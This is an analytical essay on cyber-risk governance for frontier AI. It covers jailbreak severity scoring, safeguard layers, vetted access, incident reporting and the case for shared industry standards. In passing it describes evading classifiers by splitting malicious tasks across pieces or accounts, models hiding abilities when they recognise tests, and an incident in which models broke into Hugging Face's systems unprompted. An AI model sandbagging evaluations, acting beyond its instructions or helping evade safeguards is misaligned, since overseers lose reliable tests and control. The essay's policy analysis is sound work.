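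A shared format for safety arguments would be useful even without a shared rule. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provided an early format for cyber risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the template, the developer claims that a model lacks any ability that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this claim into smaller ones. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, chooses a proxy task for each, describes the test conditions, and reports the result.

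For the mail server, a developer would argue that the danger comes from novices, that breaking into a copy of the server is a fair stand-in for a real attack, that the testers gave the model every reasonable advantage, and that the model still failed to break in. A critic can challenge any of these steps separately. Two firms that reach different conclusions about similar models can also find the step they disagree on, which is hard when each publishes only its conclusion.

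The template covers only the argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, which was a natural place to begin in 2024. OpenAI could not have made that argument for Astra, which it placed at its Critical level in September 2026. For the strongest models, the case for safety now has to rest on the safeguards.

### Safeguards at three levels

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards by where they apply. At the model level, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. At the system level, they add classifiers, account monitoring and access limits. At the societal level, they help others defend themselves, for instance by sharing what they know about attackers or finding and reporting flaws in widely used software.

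Every measure has known weaknesses. Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, so further training can undo it. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be more thorough, but the methods are still experimental. An attacker can get past a classifier by splitting a malicious project into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over many accounts. Monitoring accounts over time catches some of this, but it reduces customers' privacy.

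The Forum declines to recommend a particular combination. A common standard should probably do the same, since a firm that sells to banks and a firm with a free public chatbot need different combinations. Firms could still use a common list of the acts they guard against.

Anthropic published such a list in July 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5. It sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and other acts that help attackers far more than defenders.
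- **High-risk dual use:** writing exploits, moving through a network after a break-in, and other tasks that are routine for professional testers and dangerous from anyone else.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign:** fixing known flaws, reading logs, managing patches.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests. The classifiers also block many low-risk requests, because Anthropic leaves a safety margin by blocking whatever doesn't look clearly safe. A shared framework could adopt these risk categories and let each firm choose its own margin.

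The margin mostly blocks legitimate requests because attackers are rare. Suppose customers send a million security requests a day and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A firm with many professional customers has good reason to accept a smaller margin and check identities instead.

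A minimum strength for safeguards would need a unit of measurement. One candidate is the attacker's cost, which the research group FAR.AI estimated for four leading models under identical conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum lists standard ways to test safeguards under attack as a critical need. It recommends testing layers of safeguards separately and together, because parts that work alone can fail in combination. It also sees advantages in using outside testers, who have experience with several companies' models and don't share the developer's blind spots.

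### Grading a jailbreak

When safeguards fail, developers need to know how urgently to respond. In November 2026 the Forum released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. It plans to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

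An assessor scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The last column of the table shows the scores for a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model write working exploits for published flaws in several brands of mail server.

| Score | 0 means | 3 means | Invented case |
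|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | As capable as a model with no safeguards | 2: free tools manage only the easiest flaws, but some safeguards still hold |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign | 1: several products, one kind of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run it with little effort | 1: the user needs some skill to correct mistakes |
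| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 3: someone has posted it on a public forum |

Severity comes to 2 + 1 = 3 out of 6 and likelihood to 1 + 3 = 4 out of 6, for a total of 7 out of 12. The total maps to a rating from low to critical, but neither Tom's Hardware nor Business Standard reports the cut-offs, so 7 might be medium or high. The 1s and the 2 are also judgment calls, because Tom's Hardware describes only the two ends of each scale.

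Simply adding the scores would rank some jailbreaks wrongly. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new but is universal, effortless and widely known would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. One that fully unlocks a dangerous model but takes skill and money might score 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. A developer who prioritized by total score would fix the harmless jailbreak first.

The Forum would fix this by using capability gain to set both a floor and a ceiling for the other three scores. The ceiling presumably keeps the famous but useless jailbreak at the bottom of the scale. The floor would keep the dangerous one from being rated low just because few people know about it, which makes sense because a secret technique can become public overnight. Capability gain has this role because the other scores describe how widely and easily people can use the extra ability, so they matter only if there is some.

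The same jailbreak's score can also change over time. Suppose six months later a free open-weight model can do everything the jailbroken one did to mail servers. The capability gain would fall to 0, and the other scores would stop mattering. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

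This moving baseline is right for deciding what to fix first, because an emergency repair protects hardly anyone if attackers can get the same help elsewhere for free. The baseline would be a bad way to decide whether a model is safe to release, because every jailbreak could be rated zero while attackers as a group became steadily more dangerous. A jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and the Forum intends developers to handle such jailbreaks through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

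The draft closely resembles Anthropic's July 2026 proposal, which followed an incident that made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. Anthropic drafted that proposal with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, and all three are members of the Forum. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's version.

Anthropic's proposal also has four measures, under slightly different names, and adds them up to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops immediately.

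The two schemes differ most at the top of the capability scale. Anthropic reserves its highest score, 4, for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences. The Forum's highest score, 3, means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a moderately capable model could therefore receive the highest score from the Forum but not from Anthropic. Anthropic's definition is better for a standard meant to compare jailbreaks across companies, because it depends on what the attacker can do, while the Forum's comes closer to measuring how completely the safeguards failed.

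Anthropic also treats the calculated level as a minimum that assessors may raise but never lower. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak has no quick fix or has already exposed a critical flaw in common software. In the mail-server case, the public posting would get the highest score for discoverability. The capability gain would probably be moderate, because help with exploiting published flaws benefits novices more than experts. If Anthropic could not repair the weakness for months, it could raise the level by one.

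A shared framework would have to specify what a developer must do about a jailbreak at each rating level, and how soon, because a rating alone doesn't oblige anyone to act.

### Who gets early or less restricted access

If a model can find flaws that nobody knew about, defenders want to use it before attackers have anything similar. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer vetted defenders more than ordinary customers get, but each chooses them by its own criteria. Responsible Advanced Access, a paper by four employees of the American telecoms company Comcast, proposes common rules. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published the proposal, which is based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a software flaw privately and give the manufacturer time to fix it.

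Disclosure was once a mess. Some researchers published flaws at once, some manufacturers denied them, and companies treated the people who found them as criminals. Beginning in the late 1980s, emergency response teams worked out common procedures, which eventually became an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. The Comcast group argues that predictable rules sped up security work, and that access to powerful models needs the same treatment. A public framework should at least answer five questions:

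1. **Who is eligible?** Organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology puts them in a special position to find important flaws. The criteria and the application process should be public.
2. **What must participants do?** Keep the model secure, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with others in their field.
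3. **In what order do they get access?** In phases, so that the first participants can sort and repair what they find before the ability spreads.
4. **Who convenes and coordinates?** The United States already has suitable bodies, including industry councils and groups led by NIST, but none runs a repeatable process across sectors.
5. **Who defines the rules?** Somebody has to write down the terms of use, what counts as misuse, who enforces the terms and what happens to violators.

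The proposal gives three reasons against leaving all this to each developer. No company knows every kind of equipment in the power grid, the phone network and the banks, so a developer that chooses privately who gets a model early will leave gaps. Choosing in secret also distorts competition, because a firm with early access can promise its customers better security than a rival without it. Finally, releasing abilities faster than defenders can absorb them raises everyone's costs.

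The point about gaps is the most persuasive, since even a well-meaning developer can't choose well among industries it doesn't understand. The competition argument comes from Comcast, which has a stake in the matter because it runs the kind of network that would qualify under the first question, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The comparison with disclosure is imperfect because a reported flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the patch, but someone with access to a model can keep finding new flaws for as long as the access lasts. One dishonest participant can therefore do much more damage than one leaked report. This makes vetting more important here, but it is hard to do well. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can forge credentials, change jobs or turn against their employers, and that checking by hand doesn't scale. Strict checks would also shut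 out small organisations, which may lack the staff to get through them.

A workable split would set the same criteria and participant duties for everyone, but let each developer decide on individual applicants and require it to give reasons. The question of cost remains open. The proposal treats this work as a public service and notes that governments have sometimes paid for large repairs.

### Reporting what goes wrong

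Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some information in confidence. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes procedures for sharing information about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit any of these categories well. It may have revealed a weakness or a worrying ability, but the attack itself was neither, and nobody had broken into the models. A shared framework could add a category for harmful acts that a model commits unprompted, including those inside the developer's own systems that do no damage outside. These near misses are valuable, as they are in aviation, because there are more of them to learn from than there are accidents.

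Firms outside the Forum and independent researchers also need a route. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The researchers only had to combine simple techniques that were already public. At that volume, a duty to report every jailbreak would overwhelm the recipients, so the reporting rule needs a severity rating. For example, a critical jailbreak might go to every developer within a day, and a low-severity one into a quarterly summary.

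Anthropic takes reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles disclosures for many companies, but this arrangement covers only one developer. A shared framework could create a common reporting channel that passes a finding on to every firm whose models it affects, and could protect researchers who follow the rules from being cut off or sued. It would also need to set how much detail to share, because a full description of a working jailbreak is itself dangerous. Legal duties to report would apply in addition to these rules.

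### A date for revision

Cyber thresholds go out of date because models improve and because what counts as an advanced attack today may be part of routine defence in a few years. The Frontier Model Forum calls for continuous updates to threat models but sets no timetable. Without one, the reference model, the reference network and the list of freely available tools would become outdated at different rates.

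Six months between reviews seems reasonable, since Anthropic dropped its cyber threshold and OpenAI first applied its highest one within seven months of the Forum's report. An early review should also follow a serious incident, a test on which every leading model scores near the top, or the release of an open-weight model that changes what attackers can get for free.

The common baselines would stay fixed between revisions, so that a model couldn't fall below a threshold just because a rival had released a stronger one the week before. Developers could tighten their own rules at any time, but loosening a common rule would have to wait for the next review. When a new test replaces an old one, firms should run both for one round so that people can tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the test.

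Someone must have the authority to make these changes. An industry body could amend the text within weeks, but its members would be rewriting their own rules. A legislature might take years to change numbers it had put into a statute, though it could avoid that delay by leaving the details to an agency.

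## The case for leaving each developer its own policy

The case for separate policies comes mostly from the developers and their employees. They have an interest in keeping control of their own rules, but they are also the ones who have tried to run a company under such a policy. They give five arguments, several of which support much less than full independence.

### A developer knows its own model

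A developer knows which tools make its model perform well, what customers use it for, and how a new filter will affect the service. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, describes in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), how much of this knowledge a single safeguard can require. Anthropic wanted classifiers that would resist jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints about blocked requests, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners offering the model on other platforms ran the same classifiers. Someone writing a standard from outside would know little of this and could easily demand a safeguard that fails in practice.

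Developers sometimes use this knowledge against their own commercial interest. OpenAI's own evaluations led it to rate Astra at its Critical cyber level, so it had to strengthen the model's safeguards.

But a developer that knows its model well may still test it badly. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. An outsider with no special knowledge of the model could have asked about both. Anthropic believed it hadn't seriously underestimated the model, but it made that judgement itself.

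Developers find it hardest to judge their own models when the result could hurt the company. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. His solution was to remove the drastic consequences so that staff could describe the risk honestly. That probably makes the reports more honest, but a threshold with no consequences doesn't protect anyone.

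Another solution is to give outsiders the knowledge they lack. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These evaluators could learn most of what the staff know without sharing their stake in the result. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to let developers run their own tests, but not to let them set their own pass marks.

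### A company can revise its policy in weeks

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a computer, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out when it announced version 3.0. A detailed standard written in 2023 would have described a different kind of product. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

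Anthropic has revised its policy quickly, changing version 3.0 three times in the 91 days after it took effect on 24 February 2026. One revision fixed an ambiguity that readers had noticed in the threshold for AI research. The threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean that AI had doubled the overall rate of progress or only researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified the first meaning within six weeks. By comparison, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*).

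OpenAI also moved quickly after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. By 18 August, it was tightening security in its research environments and extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

A company can loosen its rules just as fast. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard, a stricter set of protections for more capable models, no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

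There may have been a good reason for the change. Karnofsky thinks that stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model was never realistic in the time available. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad, and he wants it to be hard for companies to change good policies for bad reasons. That principle seems right, but when a company owns the policy, the people who might have a bad reason to change it also make the decision. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, which lets outsiders object, but only after the company has decided.

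Separate policies aren't always quick to change, either. The first version of Anthropic's policy stayed in force for almost thirteen months. And a common standard doesn't have to follow ISO's timetable. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026 and said the testing of frontier models should be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Until such a body exists, it is hard to know whether it could keep up.

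### Models, products and customers differ

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on thresholds explains that developers' approaches vary "to accommodate different development and deployment contexts". An extreme example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws and released in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A shared rule that models must refuse to write exploits would defeat the model's purpose. OpenAI instead limits the danger by restricting who can use it.

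The companies also have different structures. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell frontier AI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it alongside many other products. Anthropic gives much of the responsibility for its policy to one Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI gives it to a Safety Advisory Group. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to adapt such roles to different kinds of company, so a standard that prescribed one arrangement might fit some firms badly.

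These are good reasons for safeguards and job titles to differ, but much weaker reasons for thresholds to differ. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra as Critical, although only GPT-6 Cyber is a specialist tool. If one threshold can cover such different products within a company, it could probably cover the products of two companies.

Some of the current differences also come from how developers measure risk, not from their products. The Frontier Model Forum reported that in 2025 Anthropic compared a model's danger, before safeguards, with a fixed baseline, the state of the world in 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft assessed what a model added to the tools already available. The same model could therefore count as dangerous at Anthropic and as no great addition at Microsoft, so an outsider who read only each company's verdict on its own model couldn't tell which model was more dangerous.

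Karnofsky has a partial answer to this. Outsiders can compare the risk reports that companies publish under their policies, and a good report from one firm puts pressure on the rest. Readers can see from these reports which company explains itself better, but to find out which model is more dangerous, they need results from the same test, run under stated conditions.

### Rival methods show which ones work

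Karnofsky recalls that one original aim of these policies was to provide a "testbed" for practices that laws might later require. He has found that governments are much more willing to require something if developers already do it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work.

Anthropic's experience with security shows what such a trial can teach. Its old policy led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights. Karnofsky now worries that this took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. If the whole industry had adopted Anthropic's priorities as a standard in 2023, every developer might have made the same mistake.

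For the trial to be useful to the industry, developers have to copy what works. They have done so in several cases:

- **The policy itself.** OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within a few months of Anthropic's first one, according to Anthropic. By early 2026 eleven other companies had followed it, as the Centre for the Governance of AI counted in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.
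- **Classifiers against biological weapons.** Some companies have introduced filters similar to Anthropic's.
- **A severity scale for jailbreaks.** Anthropic proposed one in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum released a closely related draft in November.
- **Evaluators inside the company.** Anthropic committed itself to Amodei's proposal in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, the Los Angeles Times reported.

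The first case is weaker evidence of imitation than it appears. METR had proposed such policies before any company published one, and sixteen companies promised governments in Seoul that they would write them. It is hard to say how many of the eleven would have followed Anthropic's example without that promise.

Other practices have not spread. When the Frontier Model Forum compared its members in 2025, none of the other five had adopted Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for first assessments. Anthropic also hoped that the whole industry, and perhaps governments, would act together when models reached its thresholds. It now says this mostly didn't happen, because models came close to the thresholds without clearly passing them. A company that can't tell whether its own model has passed a threshold will struggle to persuade its rivals to act. SaferAI's graders also found, when they combined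 the best existing commitments, that developers still have plenty to copy from one another.

So far, developers have been quicker to copy the general form of a policy than its definitions of danger. GovAI hopes that other companies will adopt Anthropic's risk reports but fears that some will use the company's 2026 policy rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Another difficulty with treating the variety of policies as an experiment is that five companies with different tests and baselines don't produce comparable results. Nobody can count the cyberattacks that a safeguard prevented, either. If the aim is to learn which safeguards work best, developers should keep their own safeguards but measure them in the same way, for instance by the resources an attacker needs to get past them.

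### A shared error would affect everyone at once

If all developers rely on the same test and it has a blind spot, they all miss the same danger. Suppose five developers' models have the same dangerous ability, and any one test misses it 20% of the time. If the developers use five different tests that err independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so at least one test catches it 99.97% of the time. A single shared test catches it only 80% of the time, because all five developers get the same result.

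This calculation assumes that the tests err independently and that whoever finds the danger tells the others. The second assumption makes an enormous difference:

| Arrangement | At least one developer finds the danger | At least one developer remains unaware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Five different tests, findings shared | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| Five different tests, findings kept private | 99.97% | 67% |
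| One shared test | 80% | 20% |

The 67% is the chance that at least one of the five tests fails, 1 − 0.8⁵. The last column matters most because an attacker needs only one model with inadequate safeguards. By that measure, five different tests with no sharing are more than three times as bad as a single shared test.

The Frontier Model Forum's members share some findings in confidence, through what Meserole called a "first-of-its-kind" mechanism, but there are only six members, and METR counted twelve companies with policies. Publication only partly helps the other firms, because experts review all the Forum's cyber material for hazards before release, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page. That review is sensible, but it means firms outside the Forum may learn of a danger late or not at all. A finding must also include enough detail for another developer to repeat the test, because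 knowing that a model crossed one company's threshold won't help a company that defines its threshold differently.

The tests don't err independently, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that hides an ability whenever it recognises a test could pass all five. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report notes that developers also often build their threat models from the same catalogues of attack techniques. Their policies already share at least one gap, since most leave out highly skilled attackers.

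If half of each test's misses have a cause common to all five tests, the danger is hidden from every test 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, each test misses it independently with a probability of about 11%, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2). All five miss the danger together about 10% of the time, so at least one catches it about 90% of the time, compared with 99.97% if all misses were independent. A sixth or seventh test would hardly help, because almost all the remaining failures come from the common cause.

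Ninety per cent is still better than 80%, so the argument still holds, but more weakly. It is also in tension with the argument from experiment, which depends on developers copying each other. Each time they copy a test, their errors become less independent.

A common standard could still allow for a variety of tests by requiring every model to take several built by different teams. If the errors were independent, each developer would catch the danger 99.97% of the time even if nobody shared anything, but there would be more testing and more false alarms. If the standard's list of threats omitted some kind of attack, however, the teams might all fail to test for it, even if their methods differed. The shared-error argument is most convincing against a common list of threats that developers treat as complete, and much less convincing against common definitions or common rules for reporting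 results.

### Always separate, or separate for now

People who want developers to keep their own policies may think the policies should always differ, or only that it is too early to unify them. The arguments from local knowledge, product differences and shared error could support permanent differences, since companies will always have different customers and any test can have a blind spot. The arguments from speed and experimentation mainly support waiting, because they weaken as the technology stabilizes and the results come in.

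Developers have mostly made the second claim. In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* recommended that companies disclose their evaluation methods in the near term and that industry-wide evaluation standards follow in the long term. In July 2025, Anthropic still expected that agreeing on safety standards could take months to years, and wanted legal requirements to start light and adapt as a consensus emerged. Ziosi and colleagues, writing from outside the industry, similarly argue that companies in a new field commonly develop their own practices and terms, and that it is good for them to harmonise these later.

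Some of the companies now seem to think it is time for common rules. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory third-party testing, with government power to block models that fail, according to the business site Digital Applied (2026). In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

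Anyone who still thinks it is too early for a common standard should say what they are waiting for, because Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. In 2025, Anthropic was waiting for a consensus on best practice. The Frontier Model Forum already sees a consensus on which two cyber abilities to worry about, and none of the five arguments rules out shared definitions of those abilities or a shared format for reporting test conditions. There is no consensus on how much uplift is "significant", so it may still be too early to set that threshold for everyone.

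## The case for a standard agreed by the industry

Supporters of an industry standard want developers to settle questions such as how much uplift counts as "significant" together, because the people with the most data on these questions work for the developers.

### Why developers might do it well

A developer knows its own model but sees only the attacks on its own service. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have pooled some of this experience since March 2025, when they signed an information-sharing agreement. By February 2026, according to the Forum, they had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to prepare guidance on how models should answer requests that could serve attack or defence, with datasets for testing the answers. Some of the material they plan to share is too sensitive to publish.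 Developers can agree on secret test questions, which would be hard to do in a statute.

Developers should also be able to agree faster than a legislature, but the Frontier Model Forum's record on speed is mixed. By the end of July 2026, three years after its founding, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Its report on cyber thresholds came out only in February 2026, more than four months after California enacted Senate Bill 53. Limited funding may partly explain the delay. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the first year and $3 million for the second. But the firms can move quickly on a narrow question. The Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks came only four months after Anthropic's proposal.

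A common test would also save work. Suppose three governments and ten banks want evidence about a new model, and each accepts only its own cyber test. The developer has to run 13 tests, but would need only one if they all accepted the same result. Small developers would gain most because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on interoperable standards for AI security, so that appropriate practices are more widely recognised, according to a joint text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. But banks and governments will accept a common test only if they trust it, and they have little reason to trust one that developers wrote alone.

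### Who would write it

The Forum is the obvious place to start because the largest American developers already meet there. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. Each of the six members has one seat on the board, and at least four of the six directors work on policy or public affairs. Outside experts advise the Forum but have no board seat.

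A formal standards body lets other people take part in the drafting. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits such bodies in the United States, including INCITS. In June 2026 ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join the INCITS project on frontier AI risk (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The project covers the whole cycle of risk management, including advanced cyber and biological threats, and the Forum's director supports it. ANSI's general rules also aim to prevent any one interest group from dominating a committee. For safety standards, the benchmark is that no group holds more than a third of the seats. This process takes time, and in June the project was still looking for participants.

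The two routes can work in sequence, with the Forum drafting a standard quickly and a formal body then testing the draft with organisations outside the Forum. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the Forum or NIST agree on the most important safety activities and then compile a detailed catalogue of measures. The proposal is modelled on a NIST catalogue for ordinary cybersecurity, which has about 1,000 measures in 20 families. Up to July 2026, the Forum had published only shorter pieces on single topics.

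Pistillo (2025) suggested a similar sequence for thresholds in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*. He proposed replacing companies' vague capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous. For the attack on the mail server, these might be reading the manufacturer's announcement, finding the fault in the code, and writing a program that triggers it. The Forum would seek an initial consensus on a list of these capabilities, which a body such as ISO or NIST would then standardise. Company policies would refer to the list, so one amendment could update all of them.

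Part of this proposal is now out of date, because precursors are most useful as early warnings and OpenAI has already placed a model at its Critical cyber level. Even so, the five checks in the Forum's 2026 cyber report are a similar short list, since the first four are mostly parts of a complete attack.

### Company policies beside international standards

A joint text could draw on both developers' own policies and international risk-management standards, which developed almost separately. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with these standards. They included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation; ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI; and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

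| Subject | Company policies | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Name a few severe risks in advance | Call for a systematic search, including for new risks |
| Thresholds | Give concrete levels of ability that trigger action | Call for reasons behind each criterion and a link to likelihood and severity |
| Tests | Say which events trigger an evaluation | Call for several methods and a clear path from results to a level of risk |
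| Responsibility | Name an officer or a group, in varying detail | Hold top management accountable, with separate oversight and enough resources |
| Outsiders | Sometimes provide for outside testing | Provide for consultation, but rarely for outside testing |
| Incidents | Sometimes set up reporting channels | General standards don't address this explicitly |
| Updates | Frequent, but the text may not improve | Slow, but organisations must keep improving their own systems |

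The comparison favours combining a company's own thresholds with the standards. Suppose a company's threshold is that its model enables a novice to break into a mail server. If the company also followed the standards, it would have to explain why it didn't choose a lower threshold, estimate how many novices would try and how much damage they would do, and have someone oversee the managers who made the decision. If it followed only the standards, it might never think to test the model on a mail server.

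Ziosi and colleagues compared documents, so their results don't show that either approach prevents attacks. The long record of standards in fields such as medical devices is encouraging, but the abilities of frontier AI models, unlike those of a pacemaker, can change every few months.

### Government help without a mandate

Governments can contribute expertise to an industry standard without imposing one. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI set out which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry and others to develop them, according to the summary on AISI's *Blog*. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements and contributes to emerging international standards, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. Practices that AISI develops with companies could therefore later become part of a formal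 standard, although AISI can't require developers to adopt them.

An institute of this kind has advantages that a trade body lacks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists technical expertise, an international focus and the power to bring people together, all inside government. An institute also doesn't sell models. According to AISI (2026), the international network it belongs to, which has members in nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. A practice that AISI develops could spread through that network to countries where the Forum has no members.

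American agencies are doing similar work. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or evaluation. Within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) was responsible, and members of a NIST consortium gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

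A shared standard may benefit most from common definitions. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to qualify as a control incident, but it fitted the Forum's reporting categories badly. An attack that an outsider provoked with malicious instructions would not qualify, so developers would still need a separate scale for jailbreaks.

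### Contracts, auditors and insurers

Someone has to detect and penalize breaches of a voluntary standard. A bank could write the standard into its contract with a developer and keep the right to cancel. An auditor could check compliance if it had access to test logs and internal systems as well as the published policy. The federal practices of October 2026 already recommend independent external auditors. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, lenient auditors may win more business.

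Insurers could charge careless firms more, as they do in American nuclear power. Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect and grade one another's plants. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Pricing AI risk would be harder, because insurers have few past claims to work from and one model's failure could affect thousands of customers at once.

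Nuclear operators also work under a regulator that can shut down a plant, so their scheme is weak evidence that self-regulation works on its own. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation. It has five recommendations for industry bodies, including the Forum, and two for national regulators.

Three older security standards make a better test of the industry's case because they range from no enforcement to enforcement by law.

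### CVSS: a common score without enforcement

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A council that advises the US president on infrastructure commissioned it because companies rated flaws on incompatible scales. The first version appeared in 2005, and FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, took over maintaining it. Nobody enforces CVSS itself, but it spread because NIST's public database of flaws published the scores and other organisations wrote them into their own rules.

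The scores depend on human judgement, sometimes heavily. Suppose anyone on the internet can take full control of a mail server without a password or any action by a user. In version 3.1, this flaw scores 5.87 for impact and 3.89 for exploitability, which add up to 9.8 when rounded up, a Critical rating. If a scorer thinks a user must first open a message, exploitability drops to 2.84 and the total to 8.8, a High rating.

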